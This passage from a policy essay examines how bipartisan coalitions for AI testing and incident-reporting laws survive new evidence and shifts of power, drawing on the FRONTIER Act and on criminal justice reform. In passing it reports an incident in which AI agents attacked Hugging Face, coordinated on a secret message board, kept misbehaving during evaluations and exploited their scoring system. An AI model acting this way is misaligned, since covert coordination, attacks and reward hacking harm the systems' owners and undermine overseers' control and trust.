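Support for testing and reporting did hold. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors. By mid-November the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules covering testing standards, independent assessment and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. In November, House members from both parties started a caucus on AI safety and innovation. Lau and colleagues write that its members plan to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response.

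None of this had produced a general federal law by December. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. The coalition can easily support bills that never come to a vote, so it has not yet had to choose between the responses in the table.

The clearest break in the coalition came only after Democrats had won Congress, when Trahan and Obernolte split over pre-emption. The shift of power did more visible damage to their partnership than four months of alarming evidence, although the evidence may also have encouraged Trahan to ask for more.

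The attack also put fairly little strain on this coalition, because bad news gives a skeptic more reason to want testing. In Ann and Ben's example, good results make Ben stop valuing testing. Three years without a serious incident would strain the coalition more, especially if companies could show that testing had delayed useful products.

### The coalition for criminal justice reform

American criminal justice reform offers a longer record of a coalition whose members had different reasons. In *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration*, Dagan and Teles (2015) explain how conservatives came to favor reducing imprisonment, with Texas in the lead and behind-the-scenes help from liberals. Liberals tended to blame structural racism for the number of prisoners, while many conservatives saw prisons as an expensive and badly run part of government. According to New America, the think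 tank that published the paper, both groups concluded that the country imprisoned far too many people at great cost, that conditions were often inhumane, and that prisons did a poor job of returning offenders to productive lives.

Crime had been falling since the early 1990s, which made reform less risky for politicians. In states such as Georgia, Oklahoma and South Carolina, Republicans passed laws to reduce imprisonment. Washington Monthly's *How do you get ideologues to change their minds* (2016) suggested that a federal sentencing bill could pass that year as well. It did not, but in December 2018 President Trump signed the First Step Act, which shortened some federal sentences and was supported by large majorities in both parties.

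In 2020 the number of murders in the United States rose by almost 30%. Opponents of criminal justice reform blamed lenient policies, while supporters pointed out that murders had also risen in places that had not changed theirs. Congress left the First Step Act in place, but some states reversed their reforms. In 2017 Louisiana's Republican legislature and Democratic governor had agreed on shorter sentences and easier parole. In 2024, under a new Republican governor, the state abolished parole for most people who committed crimes from that August onward.

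Murders were already falling nationally when Louisiana did this, so a shift in power explains the timing better than new evidence does. But the two causes are hard to separate, because fear of crime may have helped the new governor win. The First Step Act was better protected than the Louisiana package because opponents would have needed to get a repeal through both houses of Congress. An AI law passed by Congress would have the same protection, but a testing program that depends on an executive order would not.

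The comparison also suggests that AI coalitions will have a harder time. Criminologists had decades of crime figures and many states to compare, and people still interpreted the 2020 increase in line with their existing beliefs. There is no comparable data series for AI incidents, and nobody yet knows how many incidents companies have missed.

### Making an agreement last

Ann and Ben disagree after the model fails the test, but they could have agreed on a response beforehand. Suppose the rule requires the imperfect safeguards after a failure and nothing after a pass. Before the test, Ben expects a loss of 1.9 under this rule, slightly less than the 2 he expects with no test. Ann expects 14.5, compared with 19 if the developer used the safeguards on every such model. If the rule required a halt after a failure, Ann's expected loss would fall only to 13.2, but Ben's would rise to 3.7 and he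 would oppose it. Both can therefore accept the rule requiring safeguards, even though Ann knows she would prefer to halt if the model failed.

The objection is that she would then have a reason to reopen the bargain, and lawmakers can set responses in advance only for results they foresee. Few people drafting a testing law in 2025 would have included a rule for 1,200 agents that shared a secret message board. A fixed timetable can also favor one side. Under the American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. This protects Ben from endless delay, but Ann would have no protection if the agency had too few staff to finish its review in time.

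People who disagree about the future may accept a law for three years that they would reject as a permanent one, because each expects events to prove them right before it expires. But whoever is in power on that date can end the law by doing nothing, so an expiry date makes the law more vulnerable to a shift of power. It also encourages companies to wait instead of investing in compliance. A compulsory review is safer if the law remains in force until the legislature changes it, but the review date may have little to do with when evidence appears. METR's researchers concentrated on a single week of agent activity, which a legislature that had finished its review a month earlier could not have considered. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by also requiring a review after any serious incident.

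METR's independent assessment gave both parties an account of the attack that did not come only from OpenAI. Hawley relied on it when he opened his investigation, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). But METR's three researchers had only six days at the company, and Hawley complained that they could not query the internal model behind 95% of the attack activity. He also wrote that OpenAI knew the agents were misbehaving and let the evaluations continue, but the assessment did not determine when OpenAI found out.

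Better access would solve only part of this problem, because people can interpret the same evidence differently. After reading the same two reports, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote about "agent civilizations", while Olson found software that had exploited its scoring system and people who had failed to supervise it. Independent measurement can keep a coalition together only if its members agree beforehand on what a result would mean, as Ann and Ben did when they accepted the test's error rates.

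If a bill's provisions can stand alone, disagreement over one need not prevent the others from passing. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. Its sponsors could pursue rules for the most advanced models without first settling the rest of the larger draft. Trahan may now try to keep the audits and incident reporting without the original pre-emption clause.

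The objection to separable provisions is that many coalitions exist only because members accepted some provisions in exchange for others. Obernolte may have accepted audits partly in return for a single national standard, and without that standard he would have less reason to vote for them. Separable provisions are also easier to repeal one at a time. Drafters can safely separate a rule that most members want for its own sake, as seems to be true of incident reporting, but they need to keep a concession in the same bill as the provision it was traded for.
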